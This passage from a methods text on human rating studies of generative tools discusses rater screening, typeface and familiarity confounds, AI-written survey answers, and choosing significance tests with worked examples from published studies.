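|---|---|---|
| All 4 of 4 right | 6% | 11% |
| At least 5 of 6 right | 11% | 1% |
| At least 7 of 8 right | 4% | 2% |

Requiring raters to answer all four attention-check questions correctly excludes one honest rater in nine. Using eight questions and allowing one mistake excludes fewer honest raters and catches more inattentive ones, but it would make a 40-question study a fifth longer and so add some fatigue.

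Researchers should write down the exclusion rule before they collect data, so that they can't pick one that favours their system. ITU also asks for the average scores both with and without the excluded raters, so that readers can see how much the rule changes the results.

Some rules that work in studies of video quality are wrong for studies of taste. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), since replaced by a new edition (ITU, 2026), includes a method for screening raters by how well their scores correlate with others'. This is reasonable when everyone is judging the same damage to a picture. In a study of beauty, it would remove attentive raters with unusual preferences and make people appear to agree more than they do.

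A minimum response time that is too high removes raters who are simply quick. A better limit is the length of the clip plus the shortest time in which a member of the team can read the question and click, because answers faster than that can't be honest.

### Students, crowdworkers, experts and users

Attentive raters can still be the wrong people to ask. University students are easy to recruit, but a campus sample can be narrow. In the high-frame-rate study, 71 of the 85 raters were men, and all were between 20 and 30. That matters little for spotting jerky motion, but it could matter a good deal for judging whether a melody sounds sad or a font looks old-fashioned. The students in *Wakey-Wakey* were a better choice than most, since they all used emojis often and might well send animated words to their friends.

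Crowdworkers are more varied, but they use their own screens and headphones in whatever room they are in. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach*, ran three pairs of listening tests, with one test in each pair done in a laboratory and the other online. The results were comparable in most cases. However, most people can judge whether a voice sounds clear, so the finding may not extend to tasks that need training.

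Font pairing does seem to need expert raters. In *Visual Font Pairing*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2018) showed people two versions of a page layout, one with its original fonts and one with a random font in the heading or subheading. The 15 experts (design students or professionals) preferred the original 75% of the time. The 45 non-designers (crowdworkers and volunteers) preferred it 65% of the time when they saw the whole page and 60% when they saw only the part with the headings.

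Jiang and colleagues conclude that non-designers are much less sensitive to good font choices. Inattention could produce the same numbers. If a share $c$ of the non-designers' answers were random and the rest matched the experts', they would choose the original at a rate of

$$0.5c + 0.75(1 - c).$$

This gives 65% when $c = 0.4$ and 60% when $c = 0.6$. Length may also have affected the result, because the whole-page version had 20 comparisons and the cropped version had 50. The experts stayed at 75% in both versions. A few pairs with an obviously terrible font would have helped separate the explanations, since attentive but untrained people should get those right.

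Even if the difference is real, the experts' answers aren't necessarily the correct ones. A team whose tool is for professional designers should care about the 75%, and a team making posters for the general public should care more about the 65%. Averaging all 60 people's answers on whole pages would give 67.5%, which describes neither group.

Experts and the public can also be suited to different questions in the same study. Proteus is meant for people reading articles on their phones, who usually lack the time and expertise to adjust a chart, according to Liu and colleagues. Raters who work with charts are well suited to noticing wrong values, but they may easily read a chart that would puzzle an ordinary reader. Ordinary readers should therefore have judged readability and interaction.

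ITU defines an expert more narrowly than everyday usage does, as someone who knows the kinds of flaw that the system under test may introduce. Experts are useful for finding faults, but they may also mind flaws that nobody else would see. Expert or not, raters should have had no direct part in developing the system, which would rule out the co-authors who rated *SurveyWeave*'s reviews.

A good report describes the raters in some detail. The ITU asks for their age, gender and type of occupation because laboratories have obtained systematically different results from the same kind of test, possibly due to differences in their raters' skill.

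### Answers written by AI

Bylinskii and colleagues reported in 2023 that data from Amazon Mechanical Turk had become markedly worse, probably because of bots and people acting in bad faith. Language models have since made bad data harder to recognise. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people on a popular platform for recruiting research participants, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The model-written answers in the study were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT.

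Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that completes entire surveys by itself. Its answers were consistent with an invented person's background and with its own earlier answers, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. The study shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Passing such checks is no longer good evidence that a rater is human, because they catch people who don't read the question, and a language model processes all of it.

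Automated responses are harder to detect in a rating study than in a written survey, because a click on a scale contains no prose to examine. Impossibly fast answers and duplicate accounts still expose crude bots. Written comments can raise suspicion, but software that tries to recognise AI-written text also wrongly flags honest people, so a team shouldn't exclude anyone because of a flag alone.

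Raters who click at random make two systems look more alike. If many raters instead take their answers from the same model, their ratings may share its biases and show a lead for one system that people's own judgments would not support. These ratings would also agree with one another unusually well, which researchers might mistake for reliability.

The strongest protection is to know who the raters are. A researcher can watch 30 people answer in a room or on a video call, but this costs more per person and usually means a smaller, more local sample. It is affordable for studies as small as *Wakey-Wakey*, with 33 raters, or *Proteus*, with 12. In larger online studies, researchers can supervise a small additional group and compare its results with the main group's.

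## Fonts, familiarity and other confounds

Suppose a team compares two tools that animate words. If each tool uses its own typeface, the typeface is a confound because it could explain why one tool won. Even attentive raters who agree with one another can be judging the typeface instead of the animation. If both tools use the same typeface, the comparison is fairer, but the result may not generalise to other typefaces. If some raters like the typeface and others don't, that adds noise to their answers.

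More raters reduce only the noise. The average gap between two systems in a study with $n$ raters is

$$\text{observed gap} = g + c + e,$$

where $g$ is the true gap, $c$ is what the confound adds, and $e$ is random error, typically about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ if the gaps reported by individual raters have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $g = 0.5$, $c = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 1.5$. The typical error is 0.3 with 25 raters and 0.05 with 900, so a larger study gives a more precise answer of 0.9, which is still wrong by 0.4. Elangovan and colleagues similarly separate random errors, which researchers can neither predict nor control, from systematic ones, which they trace to flaws in a study's design.

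### What a typeface adds by itself

In *Exploring the Effects of Japanese Font Designs on Impression Formation and Decision-Making*, Chujo, Suzuki and Hautasaari (2023) showed online raters one chat message, "Please tell me more about Plan A", in 93 Japanese fonts. The raters judged the sender's valence, arousal and confidence, and each font received about 47 ratings. One rater's scores correlated with the average of the others' at 0.57 for valence, 0.55 for confidence and 0.38 for arousal. The words never changed, so this agreement came from the lettering. The fonts that seemed most positive and confident had thicker strokes than those that seemed most negative and unsure. In a second experiment, people were more likely to accept advice when it appeared in a confident-looking font.

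Few of the fonts conveyed a specific emotion. When raters picked the sender's emotion from a list, they chose "neutral" more often than chance for 80 of the 93 fonts. Four fonts conveyed only happiness, three conveyed only fear, and none conveyed anger or disgust. A typeface is therefore more likely to distort slider ratings of valence than choices from a list of emotions.

People also find some typefaces more pleasant than others. Medved, Podlesek and Možina (2023), in *Influence of letter shape on readers’ emotional experience, reading fluency*, had 20 students and 15 children read eight short texts in eight typefaces. On a five-point scale, readers rated the angular typefaces 0.78 points less pleasant than the round ones. That figure probably overstates the effect of roundness, because the researchers had tested 15 typefaces beforehand and kept only the four best liked and the four least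 liked. They also set each text in only one typeface, so a dull text could have lowered its typeface's score, although they had matched the texts for difficulty.

People may like round letters partly because they are easier to read. In *The Taste of Typeface*, 99 people arranged 12 typefaces by roundness, liking and ease of reading. The six best-liked typefaces were generally both rounder and easier to read than the others, so either property could explain why people liked them.

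Readers' past experience with a typeface may matter as much as the shapes of its letters. Sheen, Aman Key Yekani and colleagues (2025), in *A Further Look at Perception of Personalities in Typefaces*, asked 64 Turkish readers to rate 16 typefaces on 22 traits, from 1 to 7. Times New Roman, which the Turkish government has required for official documents since 2004, averaged 4.1 for "confident" and 1.8 for "cheap". TTKB, which the education ministry made compulsory for literacy teaching in 2017, averaged 4.4 for "friendly" and 1.6 for "formal". Sheen and colleagues suggest that people associate a typeface with the places where they meet it. This explanation fits Times New Roman better than TTKB, because the readers were aged 18 to 26 and would have learned to read before 2017. If it is right, the same typeface could affect ratings differently in another country.

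Static lettering can convey a tone of voice. *Hidden bawls, whispers, and yelps* (de Lacerda Pataca and Costa, 2022) varied the weight of letters with a speaker's loudness, their height on the line with pitch, and their spacing with duration. When 117 people tried to match the text to the right recording among similar ones, they succeeded 65% of the time on average. Animating the text made no significant difference. A study of animated words that includes no static version could easily attribute an effect to the motion that the lettering would have had anyway.

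### The typeface in *Wakey-Wakey*

*Wakey-Wakey* used the same typeface, Akronim, for both systems, but that doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Akronim's many control points help only the new tool, because FOMM works on pixels. Google Fonts describes Akronim as "brush like", and loose brush lettering may also hide small distortions that would be obvious in a plain typeface.

The paper also shows the tool's results for ten other typefaces. The researchers judged these by eye, without raters, and found that typefaces with the most control points moved most smoothly, while some handwriting styles deformed badly. Han and colleagues used a wider range of typefaces in their automatic tests, twelve across 100 cases, and they concede that their results depend on how well the letter and typeface suit the concept.

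The still font's aesthetics rating of 3.79 is a baseline, but nobody rated its emotion. Since every word was in Akronim, the typeface alone can't explain why happy and sad clips received different ratings. But it could have raised or lowered all the ratings together, which would affect how close each word seems to its GIF.

Suppose that a still word in Akronim scores 60 for valence:

| | GIF | Still word | Animated word | Change due to motion |
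|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 70 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Sad | 30 | 60 | 45 | −15 |

The motion barely affected the happy word and had most of its effect on the sad one. The happy animation looks more successful because its word is 8 points from its GIF, while the sad word is 15 points from its own. Rating a few still words on the same sliders would have shown how much the motion affected each word.

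### Differences in how systems draw and play their outputs

In *Wakey-Wakey*, the new tool scored 1.54 points higher than FOMM on similarity of motion, but FOMM's pixel drawing sometimes broke the letters. The study can't show how much of the difference came from better movement and how much from unbroken letters.

Researchers could separate the effect of cleaner drawing from that of better movement by adding a third set of clips, in which FOMM's estimate of the movement drives clean outlines. If these clips averaged 4.50 for similarity, between FOMM's 3.31 and the new tool's 4.85, then 1.19 points of the lead would come from cleaner drawing and only 0.35 from better movement. People who want an attractive animated word are right to prefer unbroken letters, whatever the reason for them, but only the 0.35 points would support a claim that the tool copies motion more faithfully.

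Differences in resolution, length and loudness are easier to remove. Researchers can export every clip at the same size and frame rate, and adjust every melody to the same volume. Length takes more care, because cutting all melodies to ten seconds hurts a system that builds slowly towards a climax more than one that repeats a short loop. Asking both systems for ten-second melodies is fairer. If sharper pictures are one of the new system's claimed advantages, raters can judge one set at each system's normal resolution and another at a shared resolution.

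### Words, prompts and hand-picked cases

The meaning of a word can affect how people judge its appearance. Sheen and colleagues cite experiments in which people read words more fluently and accurately when the typeface suited the meaning. Similarly, a bouncing "party" might seem livelier than a bouncing "invoice", even if both words move the same way.

*Wakey-Wakey* largely avoided this problem by using mock Latin. Some filler words still have a meaning, such as "dolor", one of the first words of Lorem Ipsum, which means "pain" in Spanish, but this does little harm if both systems animate the same word. The bigger drawback is that mock Latin is unlike the messages people send their friends. A study could add a few real words and animate each one twice, once with a suitable GIF and once with a clashing one, to test whether the tool still conveys the intended emotion.

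Image generators can also differ in what they draw. Given the prompt "a happy street", one system might add children with balloons while another draws an empty road in sunshine. Raters may be responding to the children. That is fine if the team claims only that its system makes happier pictures, because adding children is a legitimate way to do so. But if the team claims to control mood through colour and light, both systems should start from the same scene.

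Hand-picking confounds a comparison if researchers select the best outputs from only one system. If they instead choose cases in which both systems do well, it limits how far the results generalise.

### Three kinds of familiarity

People tend to like something more after they have seen it several times, even if nothing good came of the earlier encounters. This is called the mere-exposure effect. A 1989 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounts for about 7% of the variation in liking ($0.26^2 \approx 0.07$). That is modest but could matter when two systems are nearly equal.

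According to *Headlines win elections*, the effect of repeated exposure is reliable at about ten exposures but can reverse at 30 or more for some kinds of material. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* attributes such declines to boredom and reports that the effect seems to be weaker for paintings and drawings than for other images.

In a rating study, people may be familiar with the reference, with the genre or with a system's typical look.

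In *BRAND*, a database of brand and logo ratings, familiarity with a brand correlated with liking for it at 0.73. Familiarity may not have caused all of the liking, because people may also pay more attention to brands they like. Still, a fan of the reference, Puppy Maltese, may enjoy any word that moves like the puppy. That would raise both systems' aesthetics ratings and leave the gap between them much the same. A fan might rate similarity of motion more strictly than a newcomer, because someone who knows exactly how the puppy moves will notice where the word's motion differs.

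Raters also become familiar with a reference during the study. *Wakey-Wakey* showed each GIF twice, once with each system's output. *When twice is better than once* found that people liked repeated items more if other items came between the repeats, but not if the repeats were consecutive. With 40 questions in random order, a GIF's two appearances are consecutive only about one time in 20, so the second showing may well have had a small advantage. But each system was equally likely to come second, so this would not have favoured either on average.

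Any moving word may impress someone who has never seen animated lettering. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* that earlier studies of generative tools have reported such novelty effects, and that participants' good and bad experiences with similar tools influence their answers. Novelty would raise both animation systems' ratings relative to the still font, so part of the new tool's 0.92-point advantage over that font might disappear once people were used to moving words.

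Raters can also tire of one kind of output. In one experiment in *Changing the Tune*, people heard one, two, four or eight pieces of music that expressed the same emotion. The more they heard, the less they liked that kind of music, while their liking for music with a contrasting emotion showed no such trend. After eight pieces, they liked the contrasting music significantly more. Raters who hear eight sad melodies and then a happy one may therefore overrate the happy one.

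Raters can get used to a system's typical look, including its flaws. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* reports a similar effect with sentences. Ratings rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale as people saw more sentences of the same type, with most of the rise coming early before ratings levelled off. Practice clips should therefore come from every system.

How often one system's outputs appear relative to another's may also affect ratings. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) showed people some items nine times and other items in the same session either more or less often. People liked the nine-times items more when the others appeared less often, but the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. Items that appeared relatively often also seemed more emotionally intense.

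Repeated exposure could affect a study that compares a new system, three ablations of it and one baseline. Four-fifths of the clips would share the new system's look, so raters might like that look more and find its emotions stronger. Mrkva and Van Boven repeated individual items rather than a shared style, so the effect may be weaker in such a study. Researchers can avoid the risk by testing the ablations with separate raters.

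### Knowing that AI made it

Some people think less of a work when they know that AI helped to make it. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025), a meta-analysis of this effect, found small negative effects on perception (six studies) and on emotion and liking (27 studies), and a moderate negative effect on judgements of knowledge and meaning (26 studies). The bias may therefore affect ratings of how meaningful a picture is more than ratings of how pleasing it is. The effects varied considerably between studies, partly with people's age and the style of the art.

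When researchers compare two AI systems, raters' bias against AI-made work should lower both scores by about the same amount, unless one system's outputs look more obviously machine-made. The bias is a bigger problem when the baseline is human work. If a designer's poster beats a generated one by 0.4 points and raters knew which was which, the designer's skill might explain anywhere from none to all of the lead.

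Removing the labels helps, but raters may still guess which outputs are AI-made. Researchers can ask about these guesses at the end, though the answers are hard to interpret. A rater who thinks a picture is AI-made may dislike it for that reason, or may have guessed AI because the picture was bad.

A cleaner test is to label the same outputs at random. Half of the raters see a poster labelled as a designer's work and half see it labelled as AI-made. The poster is identical, so any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the label. Some of the labels will be false, so the researchers must tell everyone the truth afterwards.

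### Crossing two fonts with two systems

A crossed design pairs every system with every version of another factor, such as the typeface. Suppose a team tests a new tool and a baseline in both a brush typeface and a plain one. The table gives two possible sets of average aesthetics ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Possible result | Typeface | New tool | Baseline | New tool's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
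| Typeface affects both systems equally | Brush | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| | Plain | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| New tool depends on the typeface | Brush | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| | Plain | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

In the first result, the brush typeface adds one point to both systems' scores, a main effect of typeface. This effect doesn't change the comparison, because the new tool leads by 1.5 points in either typeface.

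In the second result, the size of the lead depends on the typeface, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two leads:

$$(5.0 - 3.0) - (3.6 - 3.2) = 1.6.$$

The new tool leads by 1.2 points on average, but that figure describes neither typeface well. A team that tested only the brush typeface would see a clear win in both cases but could not tell whether it would carry over to plain lettering.

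Adding words without animation would make the design more informative. Suppose that in the second result these words score 4.2 in the brush typeface and 3.8 in the plain one. The new tool's animation would then improve brush lettering by 0.8 points and make plain lettering 0.2 points worse, even though the tool beats the baseline in both typefaces.

The crossed design doesn't need longer sessions. With 20 GIFs, two systems and two typefaces, there are 80 animated clips, but each rater can judge 40. Half the raters see GIFs 1 to 10 in the brush typeface and 11 to 20 in the plain one, and the other half see the reverse. Every rater compares both systems on the same GIF in the same typeface.

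The interaction, which is the difference between the leads in the two typefaces, is harder to measure than the average lead. If the lead in each typeface has a standard error of $s$ and the two errors are independent, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{2}$ for the average lead and $\sqrt{2}\,s$ for the interaction. The second is twice as large, so measuring the interaction equally well would take about four times as many ratings. The ends of the scale can also produce a false interaction. If the new tool already scores 5.8 out of 6 in one typeface, its lead there has little room to grow.

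### Holding a factor constant, varying it or adjusting for it

Researchers should usually hold a factor constant if it has nothing to do with their claim. For example, when comparing music generators, they should play every melody at the same volume so that raters don't favor one generator just because its melodies are louder.

A factor that users will change themselves, such as the typeface or the words, is better varied in the study. The team can cross it with the systems, or draw a typeface at random for each GIF and use it for both systems. Random drawing needs no extra clips, and the result covers a range of typefaces, but it gives little information about any single typeface because each appears with only a few GIFs.

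Researchers can't control some factors and can only measure them and adjust for them afterwards. Suppose a new system's melodies last 12 seconds on average and the baseline's last 10, and that within each system every extra second adds 0.1 points to a melody's rating. The two-second difference then accounts for 0.2 points of the new system's lead, so a lead of 0.5 becomes 0.3 after adjustment.

This adjustment is trustworthy only if the two systems' melodies overlap in length. If every melody from the new system lasts more than 11 seconds and every one from the baseline lasts less, the researchers have no evidence of how a 12-second baseline melody would score. The adjustment also assumes that length itself changes the ratings. If the longer melodies also have better endings, the researchers will wrongly attribute the endings' effect on the ratings to length.

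Researchers should also avoid adjusting for an effect of the system if that effect is part of what they want to test. In *Wakey-Wakey*, adjusting for broken strokes would compare the new tool with an imaginary version of FOMM that keeps letters intact. That might help isolate the quality of the movement, but it would be wrong for aesthetics, because keeping letters intact is one of the new tool's main achievements.

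## Testing significance with few raters and few cases

Even when two systems differ only in the feature under test, one can win by luck if the raters happen to like its style or the cases happen to suit it. Researchers use significance tests to estimate how likely luck alone is to produce a lead as large as the one they observed. The result depends heavily on what they count as one independent observation, which some papers never state.

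### What a p-value means

Suppose ten people each choose between two animated words, and nine choose the new tool's. If people had no real preference, each choice would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would then be

$$p = \frac{2 \times (10 + 1)}{2^{10}} = \frac{22}{1024} \approx 0.021.$$

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no true difference and the test's other assumptions hold. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. An eight-to-two split would give 0.11, which is not significant.

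A p-value of 0.021 is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the tools are equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. Suppose 100 teams each test a new tool, and only 20 of the tools are really better than their baselines. If the tests detect half of the real improvements, they produce ten correct significant results. About 5% of the other 80 tests, or four, will also be significant. Four of the 14 significant results (29%) are false alarms, even though every team used the 0.05 threshold correctly.

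The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. If the same ten people answered the same question 20 times each and never changed their minds, there would be 180 votes for the new tool and 20 against. A test that treated these as 200 coin tosses would give a tiny p-value, but the team would have learned nothing beyond the first ten answers.

### 660 ratings from 33 people

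The averages in *Wakey-Wakey* have a milder form of this problem. Each comes from 660 ratings, but the ratings aren't independent, because the same 33 people rated the same 20 GIFs. Someone who can't stand broken letters rates FOMM lower on all 20 GIFs, and if one GIF happens to suit the new tool, all 33 people rate the tool higher on it.

The unit of analysis is what a test counts as one independent observation. To make the rater the unit, researchers take each rater's average score for the new system and subtract that rater's average score for the baseline. This leaves 33 differences to test, one per rater, instead of 660.

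In *EmoSpace*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an image generator designed to convey fine shades of emotion. They asked 28 people to rank images from six systems for each of 26 prompts, then averaged each person's ranks, which avoided treating the 728 rankings as independent observations. The new system's average rank was between 1.83 and 2.05 on the four questions, and the runner-up's was between 2.42 and 2.55. They reported no significance test or margin of error, although the 28 averages would have been enough to calculate both, so readers can't tell how much of the lead could be due to chance.

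In a separate virtual-reality study, the same team pooled the answers of 26 people who each compared 20 pairs of panoramas. They chose the new system's panorama 442 times out of 520, or 85%. If all 520 choices were independent, a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true share) would run from 82% to 88%. If each person had instead answered the same way every time, there would be only 26 independent observations, and the interval would be roughly 71% to 99%. The new system wins in either case, but the pooled count makes the size of its lead look far more certain than it is.

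### Cases are a sample too

Averaging within raters accounts for variation between raters but not between GIFs. A test on the 33 gaps shows whether new raters would probably prefer the new tool on the same 20 GIFs. But people will use the tool on other GIFs, and the study's 20 are only a sample of the ones they could choose.

Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Clark made it widely known in 1973, according to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Clark was writing about language researchers who tested a few dozen words and drew conclusions about words in general. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) complained that psychologists still seldom allowed for the problem, despite many warnings.

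Raters and cases are random factors if researchers treat them as samples from a larger group, and fixed factors if they cover everything the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Treating cases as fixed is sometimes right. Wang and colleagues built their generator around eight emotion categories and generated 25 images for each. They declined to run a significance test across the categories because these were fixed conditions, not a random sample of emotions. The prompts within each category are better treated as random, since users will write their own.

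Ignoring the variation among either raters or cases makes false positives more common. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no true effect. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation only among people or only among words gave significant results at least ten times as often as they should have.

### Adding up the uncertainty

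Suppose $R$ raters each judge both systems' outputs for $S$ cases. The variance of the average gap between the systems is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean gap}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{RS}.$$

The first variance describes how much the gap differs from rater to rater, and the second how much it differs from case to case. The third covers everything else that makes one rater's gap on one case unpredictable. Raters' generosity is not included because it cancels out of the gap. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average gap and the true one. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula and versions for many other designs.

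The residual includes particular raters' reactions to particular cases as well as carelessness. In a study of facial attractiveness that Judd and colleagues describe, 33% of the variation in ratings came from people's individual tastes for particular faces, and 26% came from error.

As an invented example, let the three variances be 0.64, 0.36 and 3.24, with 33 raters and 20 cases. The standard error is

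$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64}{33} + \frac{0.36}{20} + \frac{3.24}{660}} = \sqrt{0.0194 + 0.0180 + 0.0049} \approx 0.21.$$

Treating all 660 gaps as independent would give a standard error of $\sqrt{4.24/660} \approx 0.08$, which is much too small. If the systems were equally good, a test based on it would find a significant difference about 45% of the time instead of 5%. Testing the 33 rater averages instead would lower the false-alarm rate to about 13% when generalising to new cases, still well above 5%.

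Adding raters can't remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling cases. With unlimited raters, the first and third terms vanish, but the standard error is still $\sqrt{0.36/20} \approx 0.13$.

A tempting shortcut is to run one test on the rater averages and another on the case averages, and to claim success if both are significant. This is not strict enough. If the average gap in the example is 0.4 points, the $t$ value (the gap divided by its standard error) is 2.57 by raters and 2.64 by cases. Both are significant, since the thresholds are a little above 2. But with the full standard error of 0.21, $t$ is only 1.94, which just misses. Clark's own shortcut combines the two tests properly:

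$$t_{\text{combined}} = \frac{t_{\text{rater}} \times t_{\text{case}}}{\sqrt{t_{\text{rater}}^2 + t_{\text{case}}^2}}.$$

Here the shortcut, known in its original form as min F′, gives 1.84, slightly below the exact value. Forster and Dickinson found that the shortcut stays very close to the full calculation, but that both are too cautious when the gap hardly varies between people or the scores hardly vary between items.

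### Recalculating a published result

The *Wakey-Wakey* researchers report using "Student's t-test" for their comparison with FOMM. As well as leaving the unit of analysis unclear, they don't say whether the test was paired, meaning that it compared each rater's scores for one tool with the same rater's scores for the other. The published means and standard deviations are enough for a rough check. With $n$ observations per system, the unpaired test is

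$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}}.$$

For aesthetics, the means were 4.71 and 2.34, and the standard deviations 1.21 and 1.60.

| Unit of analysis | Observations per system | Standard error | $t$ | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 660 | 0.08 | 30.4 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Rater | 33 | 0.35 | 6.8 | 1.7 to 3.1 |
| Case | 20 | 0.45 | 5.3 | 1.5 to 3.3 |

The difference remains significant, since even a $t$ of 5.3 with 20 observations per system gives a p-value far below the reported threshold of 0.001. However, the interval is about six times as wide when the unit is the case rather than the rating. For similarity of motion, the three $t$ values are 20.7, 4.6 and 3.6, so that result also holds, but by a smaller margin.

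If the published standard deviations describe individual ratings, as this check assumes, the last row is close to a worst case because it treats all the variation as coming from the 20 GIFs. The true standard error would be larger only if raters' scores for the two tools tended to move in opposite directions. Even with a perfect negative correlation, the standard error for aesthetics would be $(1.21 + 1.60)/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.63$, and $t$ would still be 3.8. If the standard deviations describe the 33 raters' averages, the second row is the right one for generalising to new raters, and the paper gives no information about variation between GIFs.

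The comparison with the still font is weaker. The researchers take the rise from 3.79 to 4.71 as further evidence for their method, but they report neither a test nor a standard deviation for the font's score. Each rater scored the font once, so there were only 33 ratings. If their standard deviation was about 1.4, which is between the values for the two tools, $t$ would be about 2.9 with raters as the unit, and the rise would probably not be due to luck in the choice of raters.

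In some studies, whether a result is significant depends on the unit of analysis. In *EmotiCrafter* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2025), 20 students rated ten sets of images from each of two generators, giving 200 ratings per generator. One five-point question asked how well the images followed the intended changes in emotion. The new generator averaged 4.22 and the baseline 3.53, with standard deviations of 0.72 and 1.07. The same rough calculation gives a $t$ of 7.6 with 200 observations, 2.4 with 20 students and 1.7 with ten sets, the last of which is not significant. The paper reports a significant difference without stating the unit. A paired analysis of the original ratings might well support that claim, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

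### Choosing a test

Four kinds of analysis are common candidates for comparing a new system with a baseline.

| Analysis | What goes in | Main assumption | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | One average gap per rater, or one per case | The average gap varies roughly normally from study to study | Covers raters or cases, but not both |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The same gaps, put in order of size | If there is no difference, gaps in each direction are equally likely | Same as the paired t-test |
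| Ordinal model | Each answer as a category | A continuous opinion lies behind the answers | Needs extra terms for raters and cases |
| Mixed-effects model | Every rating, labelled by rater and case | Rater and case effects vary normally | Needs enough raters and enough cases |

The Wilcoxon test uses the order of the gaps, not their exact sizes. Suppose five raters have gaps of 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Their ranks, ignoring signs, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ranks of the positive gaps add up to 13 and the negative gap has rank 2, which gives a p-value of 0.19. This test is less sensitive than the t-test to one rater with a very large gap. But with only five raters it can't reach significance, since even if all five preferred the new system, the p-value would be $2/2^5 = 0.0625$.

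Researchers sometimes choose the Wilcoxon test because their ratings aren't normally distributed, as Dang and colleagues seem to have done. The test doesn't correct for the wrong unit of analysis, though. Like a t-test, it treats 200 ratings from 20 students as 200 independent observations. The Bradley–Terry model has the same weakness if it treats every vote as independent.

A mixed-effects model deals with raters and cases together. In a simplified form of the one that Judd and colleagues describe, the rating that rater $i$ gives to case $j$ from system $k$ is

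$$y_{ijk} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_k + (a_i + b_i c_k) + (u_j + w_j c_k) + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $c_k$ is ½ for the new system and −½ for the baseline, so $\beta_1$ is the average gap between them. The term $a_i$ is the rater's generosity, and $b_i$ is how much that rater's gap differs from the average. The terms $u_j$ and $w_j$ do the same for the case. The variances of $b_i$ and $w_j$ are the rater and case variances in the earlier formula. In the statistical language R, with each rating on its own line of the data file, the full model for this design is

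`rating ~ c + (c | rater) + (c | case) + (1 | rater:case)`

where the last term allows a rater to like both versions of one particular case. When only raters vary, the mixed model gives the same result as a paired t-test, so it extends the familiar method and does not compete with it.

The most common danger is leaving out a term. A model with `(1 | case)` instead of `(c | case)` allows some cases to score higher than others but assumes that the new system's lead is the same for all of them. Judd and colleagues have also seen published analyses that treated each rater's cases as unique to that rater when everyone had judged the same ones. This effectively ignores the variation between cases and can greatly increase false alarms. Large models sometimes fail to produce a stable answer, in which case Judd and colleagues suggest dropping the more complicated terms that are least likely to matter.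 With only a handful of cases, no model can estimate well how much the lead varies between them.

### Averaging ordinal answers

Likert answers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no guaranteed spacing. The t-test and the usual mixed-effects model still treat the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Researchers have argued for decades about whether to average Likert answers.

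Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, defends using t-tests and similar methods on rating data, mainly on the grounds that they are robust. They give nearly correct p-values even when the data are skewed, the samples are small or the scale points are unevenly spaced, because they depend on how the averages are distributed. In a rating study, each rater's score is usually an average over many cases, which helps further.

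Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reply that averaging can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. The order of two systems can reverse only if their ratings differ in spread. Suppose raters have opinions on a continuous scale and give the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Opinions of system $A$ average 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and opinions of system $B$ average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 2. Many raters would give $B$ a 6 or a 7 if they could, but the scale stops at 5, so $B$'s average rating is only 4.0, while $A$'s is 4.3.

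An ordinal model tries to recover the opinions behind the answers. It estimates the thresholds $\tau_k$ between neighbouring categories along with each system's average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The probability of an answer no higher than $k$ is then

$$P(y \le k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. In the example, such a model would put $B$ ahead. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend ordinal mixed-effects models for text-generation research, and warn that studies in that field have even less chance of detecting real differences than the usual calculations suggest. Rescaling each rater's answers to a common mean and spread is not a substitute. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, it can't correct for uneven steps within one person's scale.

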